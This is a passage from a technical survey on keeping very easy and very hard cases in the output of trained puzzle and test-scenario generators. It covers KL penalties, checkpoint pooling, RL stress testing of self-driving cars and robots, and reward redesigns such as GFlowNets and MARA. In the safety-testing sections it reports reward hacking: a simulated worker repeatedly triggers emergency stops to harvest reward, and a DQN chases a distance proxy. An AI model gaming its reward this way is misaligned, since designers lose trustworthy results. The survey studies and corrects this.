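The generator may also be slow to follow the band. In the idealized update, when rewards change, the exponent is the sum of all past rewards. If the hardest level has earned less than the middle one for 50 units of time and the gap then reverses, the two take another 50 units to become equally common. A KL penalty makes old rewards fade. At β = 0.1, a reward from 50 units ago has less than 1% of its original weight, and at β = 0.02 it still has 37%. A stronger penalty can therefore help a generator adapt as well as keep its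 output broader. But no such update can restore a level whose probability has reached exactly zero, as Chae and colleagues prove for Absolute Zero's training method.

### Stopping early

Early stopping is easy to apply because it needs only a saved checkpoint. In the idealized model it has no advantage over a KL penalty, but its one practical benefit is that random drift between equally rewarded topics has less time to build up.

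Choosing a checkpoint involves a compromise between reward and spread, but a better training method can give more spread at the same reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) compared checkpoints from image generators trained with two ways of selecting samples. At equal reward, one method's images were about 9% to 31% more diverse, depending on the measure.

The main drawback of stopping the generator's training is that it can't adapt as the solver improves. An untrained generator is the extreme case. In R-Zero, with a base model of 4 billion parameters, solvers averaged 45.0% on mathematics benchmarks with questions from an untrained generator and 49.9% with questions from a trained one. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 52.1% and 53.7%. Liu and colleagues also found that the solver improved more slowly when the generator didn't train. None of these comparisons tested training the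 generator for a while and then stopping, which might keep most of the benefit.

It is also unclear when to stop training. R-Zero's benchmark scores peak and then decline, with larger models peaking later, but its labels also become less accurate over the same period, so the peak may have little to do with spread. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) chooses checkpoints by their performance on the hardest recent training samples, and finds that a window of ten steps is usually enough. This method selects good solvers, so a designer who wants to keep extreme cases would need to measure the spread of the generator's output directly, for example by having a fixed solver attempt a few hundred cases from each checkpoint.

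### Pooling checkpoints

Pooling cases from different checkpoints keeps the better-targeted cases from later generators and adds cases from earlier ones. Its value depends on whether the solver is changing. If the solver is fixed, as when testers look for faults in a finished system, the range of intermediate difficulty stays the same and all the extra breadth comes from the early checkpoints.

In the five-level example, drawing the same number of puzzles from each of eleven checkpoints, equally spaced from T = 0 to T = 50, gives a pool in which each extreme makes up 3.8% of the puzzles, compared with 0.004% at the last checkpoint. Nearly half of those extreme puzzles come from the untrained reference model (T = 0). When the solver is fixed, a designer could therefore get the same share of extremes from only the first and last checkpoints, by drawing 19% of the puzzles from the reference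 model and the rest from the last checkpoint. This would also leave 78% of the puzzles at the middle level, compared with 64% in the pool.

When the solver is learning, the intermediate checkpoints add more, but their problems may overlap. Li and colleagues found that repetition in R-Zero rose steadily within and between rounds, even as R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell. Pooling its rounds would therefore bring in many variations on the same problems. It would also mix labels of different quality.

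The best evidence for pooling comes from solvers. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models answered 6.4% to 56.1% of questions correctly at some checkpoint but not at the last one, depending on the model and test. The paper's method therefore divides its attempts at a question among several recent checkpoints. A generator might similarly stop writing useful problems it once wrote, but this result doesn't show how often that happens or whether the lost problems are the easiest and hardest ones.

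SPICE, π-Play and R-Zero report average pass rates for questions from different checkpoints, and Absolute Zero also reports only averages. With averages alone, we can't tell whether the questions span a narrow range of difficulty that moves during training or a broad one that shifts. A better test would use one fixed solver to measure the full distribution of pass rates at each checkpoint, then compare a pool of cases from across the checkpoints with the same number from the last one. The calculations above suggest that the pool would contain more easy cases, but it's unclear whether it would also contain more valid hard ones.

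## Do trained generators find more failures than random ones, and are they different failures?

Generators trained to cause failures in cars and robots often find more failures than random generation does, but many of the extra failures are repeats. Few studies check whether the two methods expose different faults, and the studies that come closest suggest a lot of overlap.

These generators are rewarded when the system under test fails or nearly fails, instead of when its pass rate is near the middle. Very easy cases still earn little, so they disappear. Very hard cases are kept, because a scenario that causes a crash every time earns the full reward. Unavoidable crashes also earn the full reward, unless the designer excludes them. The system under test is fixed, so the rewarded region doesn't move as it does with a solver that learns. As with rewards for intermediate difficulty, the reward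 has no term for variety, so repeating one crash can earn as much as finding new ones.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crosswalk. At each time step, the generator sets each pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's sensor readings. The reward is

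- 0 for a collision, which ends the run
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if the run ends without a collision
- −log(1 + M) for every other step

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures in standard deviations how far the generator's action lies from what a model of pedestrians and sensors predicts. In practice, any collision scores higher than any run without one, a near miss scores higher than a distant one, and the collision that needs the least unusual behavior scores highest. A generator that fully maximizes this reward therefore never produces a second type of collision that needs slightly more unusual behavior.

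The step penalty, log(1 + M), only roughly approximates likelihood. Under the Gaussian model that Koren and colleagues use, an action's log-probability falls by M²/2. One step at M = 9 therefore lowers log-probability by 40.5, while nine steps at M = 1 lower it by 4.5 in total, so nine small deviations are far more likely than one large one. But the penalty is 2.3 for the large deviation and 6.2 for the nine small ones, so the generator gets more reward for the large one. The scenario with the highest reward may therefore not be the most likely failure.

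### The same collision 25 times

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable collisions and to find the same type repeatedly. In one experiment, two cars approached a crosswalk with two pedestrians, and coming too close counted as a failure. They searched for 25 failures using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible action sequences. In all 25, the lead car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it.

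They then added a trajectory-dissimilarity reward. To compare two paths, τ₁ and τ₂, it cuts each into n segments, finds the center of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centers:

D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) Σ ‖c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢ‖

The reward for a failure is now γ times its average distance from the best failures found so far, instead of zero. The constant γ sets the weight given to variety. The search ran for the same number of iterations as before.

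| Type of failure | Original reward | With dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The entropy over the three types rose from 0 to 1.36 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58. An engineer would find it more useful that ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the cars' driving. The bonus did not remove the other 15, since it rewards a collision for being different whether or not the car was to blame.

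Tree search has no trained policy, so the reward and the search were enough to cause the repetition without the boost that policy-gradient training gives to common outputs. The method also returns the failures with the highest rewards, so near-copies of the top failure could have filled the list even if the search had found other types.

Corso and colleagues examined whether the car was at fault in a separate experiment with a trained policy. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. They then counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a set of safe-driving rules, and in most of the resulting collisions the car had broken the rules for more than a quarter of the run. Neither experiment included random generation, so they show how the reward affects which failures are found, but not whether a trained generator does better than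 a random one.

### A replication that corrected the baseline

In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, a tester based on reinforcement learning, caused a self-driving system to violate more of its requirements than random generation did. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in CARLA, a driving simulator. The generator makes small changes to a vehicle ahead, a pedestrian and the weather while the tested car drives one of three routes. It tries to make the car violate six requirements, such as staying in lane and not hitting the vehicle ahead. Each method ran 20 times per route, for four hours each time.

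Under the original code's default setting, the random baseline registered a collision only when the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. The simulator's sensors often detected a crash while that distance was still slightly above zero, so the baseline missed these crashes. MORLOT counted them because its code set the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor detected a crash.

| Average violations per run | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
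|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random, distances only | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |
| Random, with collision sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |

With the sensors on, random generation did about as well as MORLOT, with no statistically significant differences. Giamattei and colleagues found two reasons why MORLOT did no better. Its training method, Q-learning, keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. MORLOT described a situation by 19 variables, many of them continuous, so it rarely encountered the same situation twice and could learn little from the table. It also targeted whichever unbroken requirement currently earned the highest reward, so it wasted time on attempts to make the car hit static objects. Getting close to these objects earned high rewards, but the car never hit one in any run.

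They then replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), and gave it only one requirement to break, that the car must not hit the vehicle ahead. On the straight and right-turn routes, the DQN generator caused about twice as many of these collisions as random generation. Table-based Q-learning with the same single requirement still did no better than random, so the improvement seems to have come from the network.

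On the left-turn route, the DQN caused fewer collisions than random generation. Its reward was a million points for a collision, and otherwise one divided by the distance between the tested car and the vehicle ahead. The DQN learned to turn the vehicle ahead back toward the tested car, which reduced the distance but rarely caused a crash on that route. As with PROPEL's probe, training maximized a proxy that didn't always match the designers' goal.

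The two methods caused crashes in different places. On the straight and right-turn routes, the DQN steered the vehicle ahead of the tested car into obstacles on the right. On the left turn, random generation mostly sent that vehicle straight on into the first obstacle. But in all of these crashes, the tested car failed to avoid a vehicle that had stopped partly in its lane. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups incidents into one failure mode if the same specific fix would detect or prevent them all. By that definition, most of these collisions probably belong to a single mode, and the DQN mainly found it more often.

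### More collisions, but hardly more types

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, sorted the failures they found by type, which better shows whether the failures differ. They trained a simulated factory worker to collide with a mobile robot, from three starting positions and with three settings of the robot's laser scanner. Collisions didn't count if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind. They also kept the random baseline from walking into walls, because it did badly without that help.

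The better of Huck and colleagues' two trained generators caused more collisions than random generation in 24 of 27 comparisons. They classified the collisions by features such as direction and speed, which gave eight or nine possible types per setup. Across the nine setups, the better generator found 62 of 78 possible types, the other trained generator 61, and random generation 59. Training therefore did not reduce the number of types found, contrary to the common expectation, although Huck and colleagues did see the better generator return to similar collisions.

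The totals hide some differences. In one setup, random generation found seven failure types and the better trained version found five, so at least two types were found only by random generation. In another setup, the numbers were reversed. A tester who used only one method would have missed types in both cases.

Some of the variety in the trained versions' collisions may come from how the study counted them. The totals include collisions from early in training, when the generator was still acting largely at random, so the count is similar to pooling cases from many checkpoints. A test suite drawn only from the final generator could have been much less varied.

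The weaker trained version also showed reward hacking, in which a generator earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. It received points at every time step for being close to the moving robot, and many more for a collision, which ended the run. The simulated worker often stepped in front of the robot, triggered an emergency stop, moved away so that the robot restarted, and repeated this instead of colliding. Huck and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only the highest risk reached in each run. They no longer saw reward hacking, and average computing time fell by 19% to 61%, depending on the setup.

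### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The more recent *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two trained testers with random search in a pilot study. Both trained testers were significantly better at making the vehicle violate several requirements at once, which doesn't support a general rule that random generation is as good as training.

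Their main experiment suggests that a fixed reward makes scenarios less varied. One tester combined two goals, such as causing near misses and making the ride uncomfortable, with equal weights. The other drew new weights for each training episode and learned to act on whatever weights it received. The two caused about the same number of collisions, but the vehicles' movements were clearly more varied in the second tester's scenarios. This would make sense if a single set of weights has one best strategy and changing weights have several. The testers also used somewhat different learning algorithms, so the weights may not explain all of the difference.

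*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five methods that generate large numbers of unusual test inputs. Most of these methods search for inputs instead of training a generator by reinforcement learning. On simple tasks, random testing did better than many of them in the number and variety of crashes it found and in how efficiently it found them. Guidance mattered more in a complex driving simulator. MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but a limited range of them. When Kang and colleagues retrained the tested systems on the crashes, methods designed for diversity brought the largest improvements, which is some evidence that variety has practical value.

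They also checked validity, counting a crash only if a separately trained, more reliable system could complete the same test. Without such a check, a method can raise its score by producing impossible tests. This can inflate the scores of trained generators most, because they learn to produce whatever scores well.

Search methods can also narrow to a few kinds of failure. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict which tests will fail before running them in a simulator. On one driving task, a genetic algorithm guided by this model found 3.8 new failures per run, in an average of 1.1 clusters of behavior. Using the same model only to rank candidate tests led to 12.2 failures in 4.8 clusters. The genetic search may have concentrated on a dense group of failures around one starting road.

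### Using a trained generator to start a search

A designer can combine the two kinds of generator. *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) describes RIGAA, a genetic algorithm that uses a trained generator only at the start. The trained generator supplies 40% of the first population of test scenarios, and a random generator supplies the other 60%. The algorithm then repeatedly combines and alters the most promising scenarios.

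On its own, the trained generator produced harder but less varied tests. On its roads, an average of 66% of the simulated car's area left the lane, compared with 35% on random roads. Its roads scored 0.84 for variety and random ones 0.96, on a scale where 1 means that two roads share no elements. These results came after tuning. Without an entropy bonus, the generator kept repeating a particular sequence of actions, and a bonus of 0.005 largely solved this. The generator also earned extra reward for road elements it hadn't used before.

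With its trained generator, RIGAA found an average of 25.7 failures in two-hour runs, about a quarter more than the 20.6 found by the same search with an entirely random first population. The failures were about equally varied in both. Training the generator took around seven hours, not counted in the two hours, but that time is easier to justify if a team reuses the generator for many runs.

Humeniuk and colleagues varied the trained generator's share of the scenarios from 20% to 100% and found no substantial difference in the difficulty or variety of the final tests. This is probably because the genetic algorithm randomly alters scenarios and removes near-duplicates throughout the run. We can infer little from this result about a generator whose output goes straight into a test suite.

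Some evidence also suggests that training led to different tests. For a walking robot in a maze, the trained generator tended to produce mostly horizontal walls, and the search developed this pattern into the hardest maze of the study. Searches that started from random mazes typically ended with an irregular mix of horizontal and vertical walls. The mazes clearly differ, but they could still expose the same fault in the robot.

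*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) first trains a car to cause collisions on a highway, with a bonus only if the car kept a safe distance when it began its maneuver. It then replays the car's successful actions while a genetic algorithm varies the starting positions, lanes and speeds. With the same number of tests, this finds 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained car alone, which had seen only a narrow range of starting conditions. The roughly 200 unique failures for each tested system fell into about 12 patterns, so a count of failures can make the testing look much broader than it is.

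### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose that random generation produces a particular case once in 1,000 draws. The chance that *n* draws include it at least once is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 99.3% for 5,000 draws. A trained generator that gives the case zero probability never finds it, however long it runs. If a share ε of the 5,000 draws comes from the random generator and the rest from the trained one, the chance is

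1 − (1 − ε/1000)⁵⁰⁰⁰

With ε = 10%, this is 39%. The table adds a second case, which the trained generator produces once in 1,000 draws and the random one never produces. The last column assumes that the trained generator finds twice as many failures per draw, roughly as the DQN did on two of its three routes.

| Random share of 5,000 draws | Chance of finding the random-only case | Chance of finding the trained-only case | Total failures, relative to no random draws |
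|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 39% | 98.9% | 95% |
| 25% | 71% | 97.7% | 88% |
| 50% | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 0% | 50% |

Giving the random generator 10% of the tests reduces the total failures found by 5%. It lowers the chance of finding the trained-only case by less than half a percentage point, because the lost draws would mostly have repeated earlier finds. However strong the trained generator is, the loss can never exceed 10% of the failures it would be expected to find alone. A team looking for unknown faults usually has reason to accept this loss if it can run enough tests, but a team that only needs many examples of a known fault does not.

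A 95% chance of finding a one-in-N case requires about 3N random draws. For a one-in-1,000 case, that means 3,000 random draws, or 60% of this 5,000-draw run. If only 10% of the draws were random, the run would need 30,000 draws in total. For a one-in-a-million case, the 500 random draws in a 10% share of this run have a 0.05% chance of success, and some form of guided search is the only realistic option.

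Slow simulators make the problem worse. A road test in the RIGAA study took 10 to 40 seconds, so two hours allow 180 to 720 tests. If 10% of those tests were random, the chance of producing a one-in-1,000 case would be only 2% to 7%. Even if all of them were random, the chance would be at most about half. The system also may not fail every time the case appears. If it fails only one time in ten, 500 random tests have about a 5% chance of revealing the failure.

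A probability just above zero is not much better than zero. In the earlier five-level example with β = 0.02, each draw from the trained generator has a 1 in 27,000 chance of being one of the hardest puzzles, so 5,000 draws have only a 17% chance of including any. If 500 of those draws came from the reference model instead, they would include about 100 such puzzles.

A random generator also tends to miss certain failures. In the CARLA tests, it chose among 17 actions at each step. Only four of them affected the path of the vehicle ahead, and steering left and right tended to cancel out. The chance of choosing one particular steering action on five given steps in a row is about one in 1.4 million. Drawing whole scenarios at random, including positions and speeds, would cover sustained maneuvers much better than drawing each action separately.

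Random draws can also be used to estimate the failure rate, even when they find no failures. If 500 draws reveal none, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under the distribution they were drawn from is below 0.6%. A trained generator's raw failure count can't support such an estimate, because training steers the generator toward failures. Neither can an archive that keeps one case per type, because it discards how often each type occurs.

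## Can the reward be redesigned so that easy and hard cases survive?

A redesigned reward can keep very easy and very hard cases only if it gives them some reward. Several recent methods instead spread probability across cases that already get a high reward, which can bring back a lost topic but not the very easy or very hard cases. One way to test a method is to work out how often the trained generator would write a valid puzzle that the solver gets right only 5% of the time. Moving the reward's peak fails this test because it replaces one narrow range of difficulty with another.

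### Telling the generator how hard to aim

The most direct solution is to ask the generator for a range of difficulties instead of a single one. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, for a simulated agent in a room of colored objects. In the harder version of the task, the agent has to get two given colors side by side in the center of its view, which can mean carrying one object over to another. The generator, which they call a setter, proposes a goal based on a target pass rate f and some random noise, which lets it propose different goals for the same f. Because f is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a tenth of the requests are for goals that the agent reaches less than 10% of the time, and another tenth are for goals it reaches more than 90% of the time.

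A third network, the judge, predicts the solver's chance of reaching each goal. It needs only one attempt per goal, because it learns from many similar goals at once. The setter then minimizes the sum of three losses:

- The feasibility loss is (J − log(f/(1 − f)))², where J is the judge's estimate of the log-odds of success. It is zero when the goal is exactly as hard as requested.
- The validity loss makes the setter more likely to propose goals that the solver has reached before, even by accident. Most of the goals that the setter can express are impossible.
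- The coverage loss is the average log-probability of the setter's goals, so reducing it raises their entropy.

Because the feasibility loss uses log-odds, it penalizes the same miss more heavily near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. If the requested pass rate is 0.05 and the goal's actual pass rate is 0.01, the loss is 2.7. The same miss of 0.04 from a requested rate of 0.5 adds only 0.03.

Racanière and colleagues tracked the entropy of the goals on the color-pair task. It immediately rose almost to its maximum, then slowly fell as the other two losses took effect. Some of this fall is desirable, since the setter has to stop proposing impossible goals. Without the coverage loss, entropy was lower early on and later collapsed further. With only the coverage loss, it stayed near the maximum, but most goals were impossible or out of the solver's reach, and the solver did worse. High entropy alone is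 therefore a poor sign that the range of goals is useful. The solver needed all three losses to do well on color pairs, though some subsets were enough for single colors.

The setter also came close to its targets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the single-color task. The solver's average score was slightly above each target, probably because the solver had improved since the judge's last update. This is encouraging, but the check left out targets near 0 and 1. A matching average also doesn't show that individual goals had the requested difficulty, because an equal mix of trivial and impossible goals has an average pass rate of 0.5.

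Under the variance argument, the solver learns somewhat less from each attempt when target pass rates are spread uniformly than when they are all 1/2. The average of p(1 − p) over all pass rates p is 1/6, two thirds of its maximum of 1/4.

A language-model version could put f in the prompt and give the generator a reward of −(s − f)², where s is the measured pass rate. With G attempts, the average penalty is

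(p − f)² + p(1 − p)/G

The second term comes from noise and disappears at p = 0 and p = 1, so it pushes the generator too far toward the extremes. With eight attempts, a generator asked for a success rate of 0.25 earns the most from a puzzle with a rate of 0.21. For any request below 1/16, it earns the most from a puzzle that the solver never gets right, such as one with no solution. Adding s(1 − s)/(G − 1) to the reward cancels the noise term on average. The judge in the setter-solver method avoids most of this problem because it estimates p directly.

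### Sampling in proportion to reward

Reward-proportional sampling keeps the original difficulty reward but changes how the generator uses it. A case with half the reward of another should appear half as often, instead of disappearing. In the five-level example, the rewards add up to 0.72, so the middle level gets 0.25/0.72 = 34.7% of the output, each neighbor gets 26.0%, and each extreme gets 6.6%, a third of the 20% it would get under uniform generation.

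These shares are close to those under a KL penalty of β = 0.1. But doubling the reward would make the penalized generator much narrower and would not change proportional sampling. Adding a constant to the reward does not affect ordinary training, because the baseline cancels it, but it does change proportional sampling. If every valid puzzle earns an extra 0.1, each extreme's share rises from 6.6% to 12.1%. A designer can therefore set the share of extreme cases with a small minimum reward.

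Under proportional sampling, the shape of the difficulty reward still affects each level's share. Absolute Zero's reward with eight attempts would give the hardest level a 16.5% share and the easiest only 2.9%. A puzzle that the solver never gets right gets zero reward under either scheme, so it is never sampled.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a model to sample this way. Bengio, Jain and colleagues developed them for designing molecules, where a laboratory wants a varied batch of promising candidates (*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, 2021). A GFlowNet builds an object in steps and assigns a flow to each step. The flow into each unfinished object must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into a finished object must equal its reward. The model chooses each step with probability proportional to its flow.

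Suppose a puzzle generator first chooses short or long numbers, and short numbers lead to the two easiest levels and long numbers to the other three. The long branch carries 0.485 of the total flow of 0.72, so the generator takes it 67% of the time. From that branch, it reaches the hardest level 0.0475/0.485 = 10% of the time, so 6.6% of all puzzles are at that level.

Bengio and colleagues prove that when the flows balance, each object's share of the output is proportional to its reward, however many paths lead to it. Two equally rewarded end points with 35 and 7 paths, as in Sinha and colleagues' grid, would each get half of the output. The proof requires every reward to be positive, and it allows training on samples from another generator as long as that generator can produce every object.

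That freedom is useful because a GFlowNet trained on its own samples may never find the rare cases. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) demonstrates this on a chain of 100 states, where the reward is 101 at each end and 1 everywhere between. The far end should receive about a third of the samples, but training did not converge in a reasonable number of iterations. Hard puzzles that the generator has never written pose the same problem.

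In testing, a designer can give extreme cases the highest reward. *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026) uses GFlowNets to generate financial stress scenarios and directs more of the output to high-impact ones. Sampling in proportion to reward then mainly preserves different kinds of crisis, such as a liquidity shortage, and the extremes need less protection from the reward.

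### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues aim for the same distribution with a small change to GRPO, which they call inverse probability scaling. For each group of samples, the algorithm counts how often each outcome occurs and divides its reward by that frequency, or by a minimum ε if the frequency is lower. The rest of GRPO stays the same. This cancels the probability multiplier that favors common outcomes. With exact frequencies, the logit of outcome *i* changes at the rate

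dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − πᵢ Σₖ rₖ

which is zero when the outcome's share equals its share of the total reward.

The test used HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems that each have many right answers, all known in advance. The score is the percentage of those answers that the trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
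| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, though the 43.9% figure comes from the best of the 15 combinations of group size and ε tested. The median was 33%, and every combination beat GRPO.

The results for molecule design are harder to interpret. On one task, Sinha and colleagues found one molecule above a reward threshold of 0.80 with the existing REINVENT method and 1,478 with inverse probability scaling. But GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task of the same name and found 5,433 at the same threshold. Sinha and colleagues allowed only 5,000 evaluations, but GX-Chen and colleagues needed 1,427 to find their first 100 molecules, so a weak baseline probably accounts for much of the reported gain.

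The method evens out the frequencies of only the outcomes the designer chooses to count. In the grid with two end points, it kept both at similar frequencies, but the model still settled on a few paths to each. If the outcomes are difficulty levels, a generator could produce the right share of each level by repeating one puzzle per level. If the outcomes are exact texts, the puzzles in a group are usually all different, so their frequencies are equal and dividing by them has no effect after GRPO rescales the rewards.

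### Why small groups lose the extremes

A frequency measured in one group is unreliable, and for rare levels the error does not average out. If a level appears in a group of G puzzles, its rewards add up to G·rᵢ, whether it appears once or five times. If it is absent, it gets nothing. Averaging the update over all possible groups, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, shows that the shares settle where

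πᵢ is proportional to rᵢ · (1 − (1 − πᵢ)^(G−1))

The last factor is the chance that the level appears at least once in G − 1 draws. For a rare level, this chance is about (G − 1)πᵢ, so the level survives only if its intended share is above roughly 1/(G − 1). The table gives the result for the five-level example.

| Group size | Each extreme | Each neighbor | Middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 29.1% | 41.7% |
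| 16 | 1.5% | 29.0% | 38.9% |
| 32 | 5.6% | 26.6% | 35.5% |
| 64 | 6.5% | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| Exact frequencies | 6.6% | 26.0% | 34.7% |

With groups of eight, a method that should keep 13% of the output at the extremes eventually loses all of it. Random drift would make this worse.

The experiments fit this for small groups. With groups of four, the score on causal graphs was 17.6%, hardly better than GRPO's 16.0%. All three values of ε gave the same score, as expected, because no outcome in a group of four can have a frequency below 0.25. In larger groups the scores varied between 26% and 44% without a clear pattern, so the advice of Sinha and colleagues to use moderate groups with mild limits on the frequency has only weak support. Their best score came from the highest ε they tried.

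*F-GRPO* (2026) finds that ordinary GRPO can also lower the probability of rare correct answers that a group happens to miss. Counting frequencies over many batches would improve the estimates used in inverse probability scaling, but the scaling would then multiply the reward for a puzzle type that appears once in 27,000 draws by 27,000. Such large multipliers make training unstable, so the method needs ε.

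### Continuous outcomes

Counting doesn't work when no two outcomes are exactly alike. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, divide each reward by a measure of how crowded its neighborhood is. The algorithm turns each outcome into a point y, and computes

ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² / 2h²)

over the whole group, including the outcome itself. An isolated point has a density near 1, and a point with three near-copies has a density near 4. The width h determines how close counts as near. If h is tiny, every density is 1 and the rewards don't change. If it is huge, every density is the same and GRPO's rescaling cancels the effect.

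Their main test has a known answer. A model moves through a square and can stop at any point, and the reward has four equally high peaks. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | GRPO | Density scaling | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples at each peak | 0, 0, 0 and 100% | 24% to 26% | 19% to 32% |
| Average reward | 6.96 | 4.59 | 3.44 |

Density scaling divided its samples almost perfectly among the four peaks, but the samples must be bunched too tightly around each peak, because their average reward is too high. The peaks are about 7.07 high, and a model that sampled exactly in proportion to this reward would average about 3.54. The GFlowNet's average is close to that value, while density scaling's is well above it.

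Another of their measures, the share of samples in the low-reward area outside the peaks, gives a consistent result. The correct share is 5%. Density scaling missed it by 4.4 percentage points and the GFlowNet by 0.1. Density scaling's share was probably about 0.6%, given its high average reward. For a generator, the low-reward area corresponds to the very easy and very hard cases, so density scaling seems to preserve variety among the best cases much better than it preserves extremes.

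Shekhawat and colleagues also trained language models to rewrite prompts for an image generator. The reward was 1 for any image whose match with the original prompt met a threshold of 0.20. In one setting, density scaling raised the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different images, from 9.5 to 20.1, but the average match fell from 0.26 to 0.22. A flat reward allows this drop because all images that meet the threshold earn the same amount, so a designer who wants a safety margin has to set the threshold higher.

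The width h must also be chosen carefully. In a separate comparison, the Vendi score was 19.8 at h = 25 and 12.1 at h = 30. For a problem generator, the choice of y matters at least as much. If y represents only the topic, the scaling preserves a range of topics but may not preserve a range of difficulties. A designer who wants both could include the measured pass rate as a coordinate of y.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's usual objective and adds a term that pulls the model's relative preferences within each group toward exp(r/α), where α sets how much a difference in reward matters. On a set of hard optimization problems, average solution quality was 43.9% of the reference level, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The new term applies only to cases that appear in the group, so it can slow the loss of rare puzzles but can't restore those the generator no longer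 writes.

They blame the collapse of earlier methods on the reverse KL, which they say makes a model settle on one peak. Those methods include FlowRL, a version of GFlowNet training for language models that did about as badly as GRPO on HypoSpace. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the general argument, arguing that a flexible enough model reaches the intended distribution with either direction of the KL. If they are right, FlowRL's failure probably comes from training on limited samples, and changing the direction alone would not fix it.

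### Making all good cases equally likely

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. It starts from the optimum under a KL penalty, πᵢ ∝ π₀ᵢ exp(rᵢ/β), and works out which rewards would make all good outcomes equally common. The designer sets a threshold τ. In each batch, the algorithm picks an anchor *z*, the outcome above the threshold that the reference model is most likely to produce. Outcomes below the threshold keep their old reward, and each outcome *y* above it receives

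r(z) + β · log( π₀(z) / π₀(y) )

When this goes into the formula for the optimum, π₀(y) cancels, and every outcome above the threshold gets the same probability as the anchor.

When choosing between 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both answers about equally often, while ordinary training nearly always collapsed to one. On creative chat prompts, MARA raised the average number of distinct answers from 3.9 with RLOO to between 4.1 and 4.6. It also raised scores from a separate reward model, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve. In molecule design, the gains were small: MARA produced 4% to 12% more good molecules than REINVENT.

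The threshold determines whether extreme puzzles survive, and so whether the method passes the test. With τ = 0.18 in the five-level example, the three middle levels each make up a third of the output. At β = 0.02, each extreme falls from 0.004% to 0.001%, because the levels next to the middle one now earn the same reward as it does. With τ = 0.04, all five levels are above the threshold and each makes up 20% of the output. At that threshold, though, the difficulty reward does little more than check that a puzzle is solvable and not trivial.

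Applying MARA to whole puzzles is also risky because it makes individual texts equally likely. A level with a thousand possible puzzles would get ten times the output of a level with a hundred. MARA also rewards unlikely wording. At β = 0.02, a puzzle that the reference model is a billion times less likely to write than the anchor gets an extra reward of 0.41, which is more than the full range of the variance reward. Long texts can easily differ in probability by that much. Applying the formula to difficulty levels instead would avoid these problems, but the designer would have to estimate how often the reference model writes puzzles at each level.

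### Flat bands and chosen histograms

A flat-topped reward such as D²Evo's treats all pass rates within its band equally. It doesn't reward the generator for covering the whole band, so the starting distribution and random drift determine where in the band the puzzles fall. Puzzles too easy or too hard for the band still get little or no reward.

A wider band helps less than it appears to. Chen and colleagues give a full point unless all the solver's answers agree or all differ. If we replace agreement with correctness, the average reward for G attempts is

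1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight attempts per puzzle, the reward is 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.90 at p = 0.25 and 0.34 at p = 0.05, so it still favors intermediate difficulty. With 64 attempts, the reward at p = 0.05 rises to 0.96, which makes it nearly flat across this range, but each puzzle takes eight times as many attempts.

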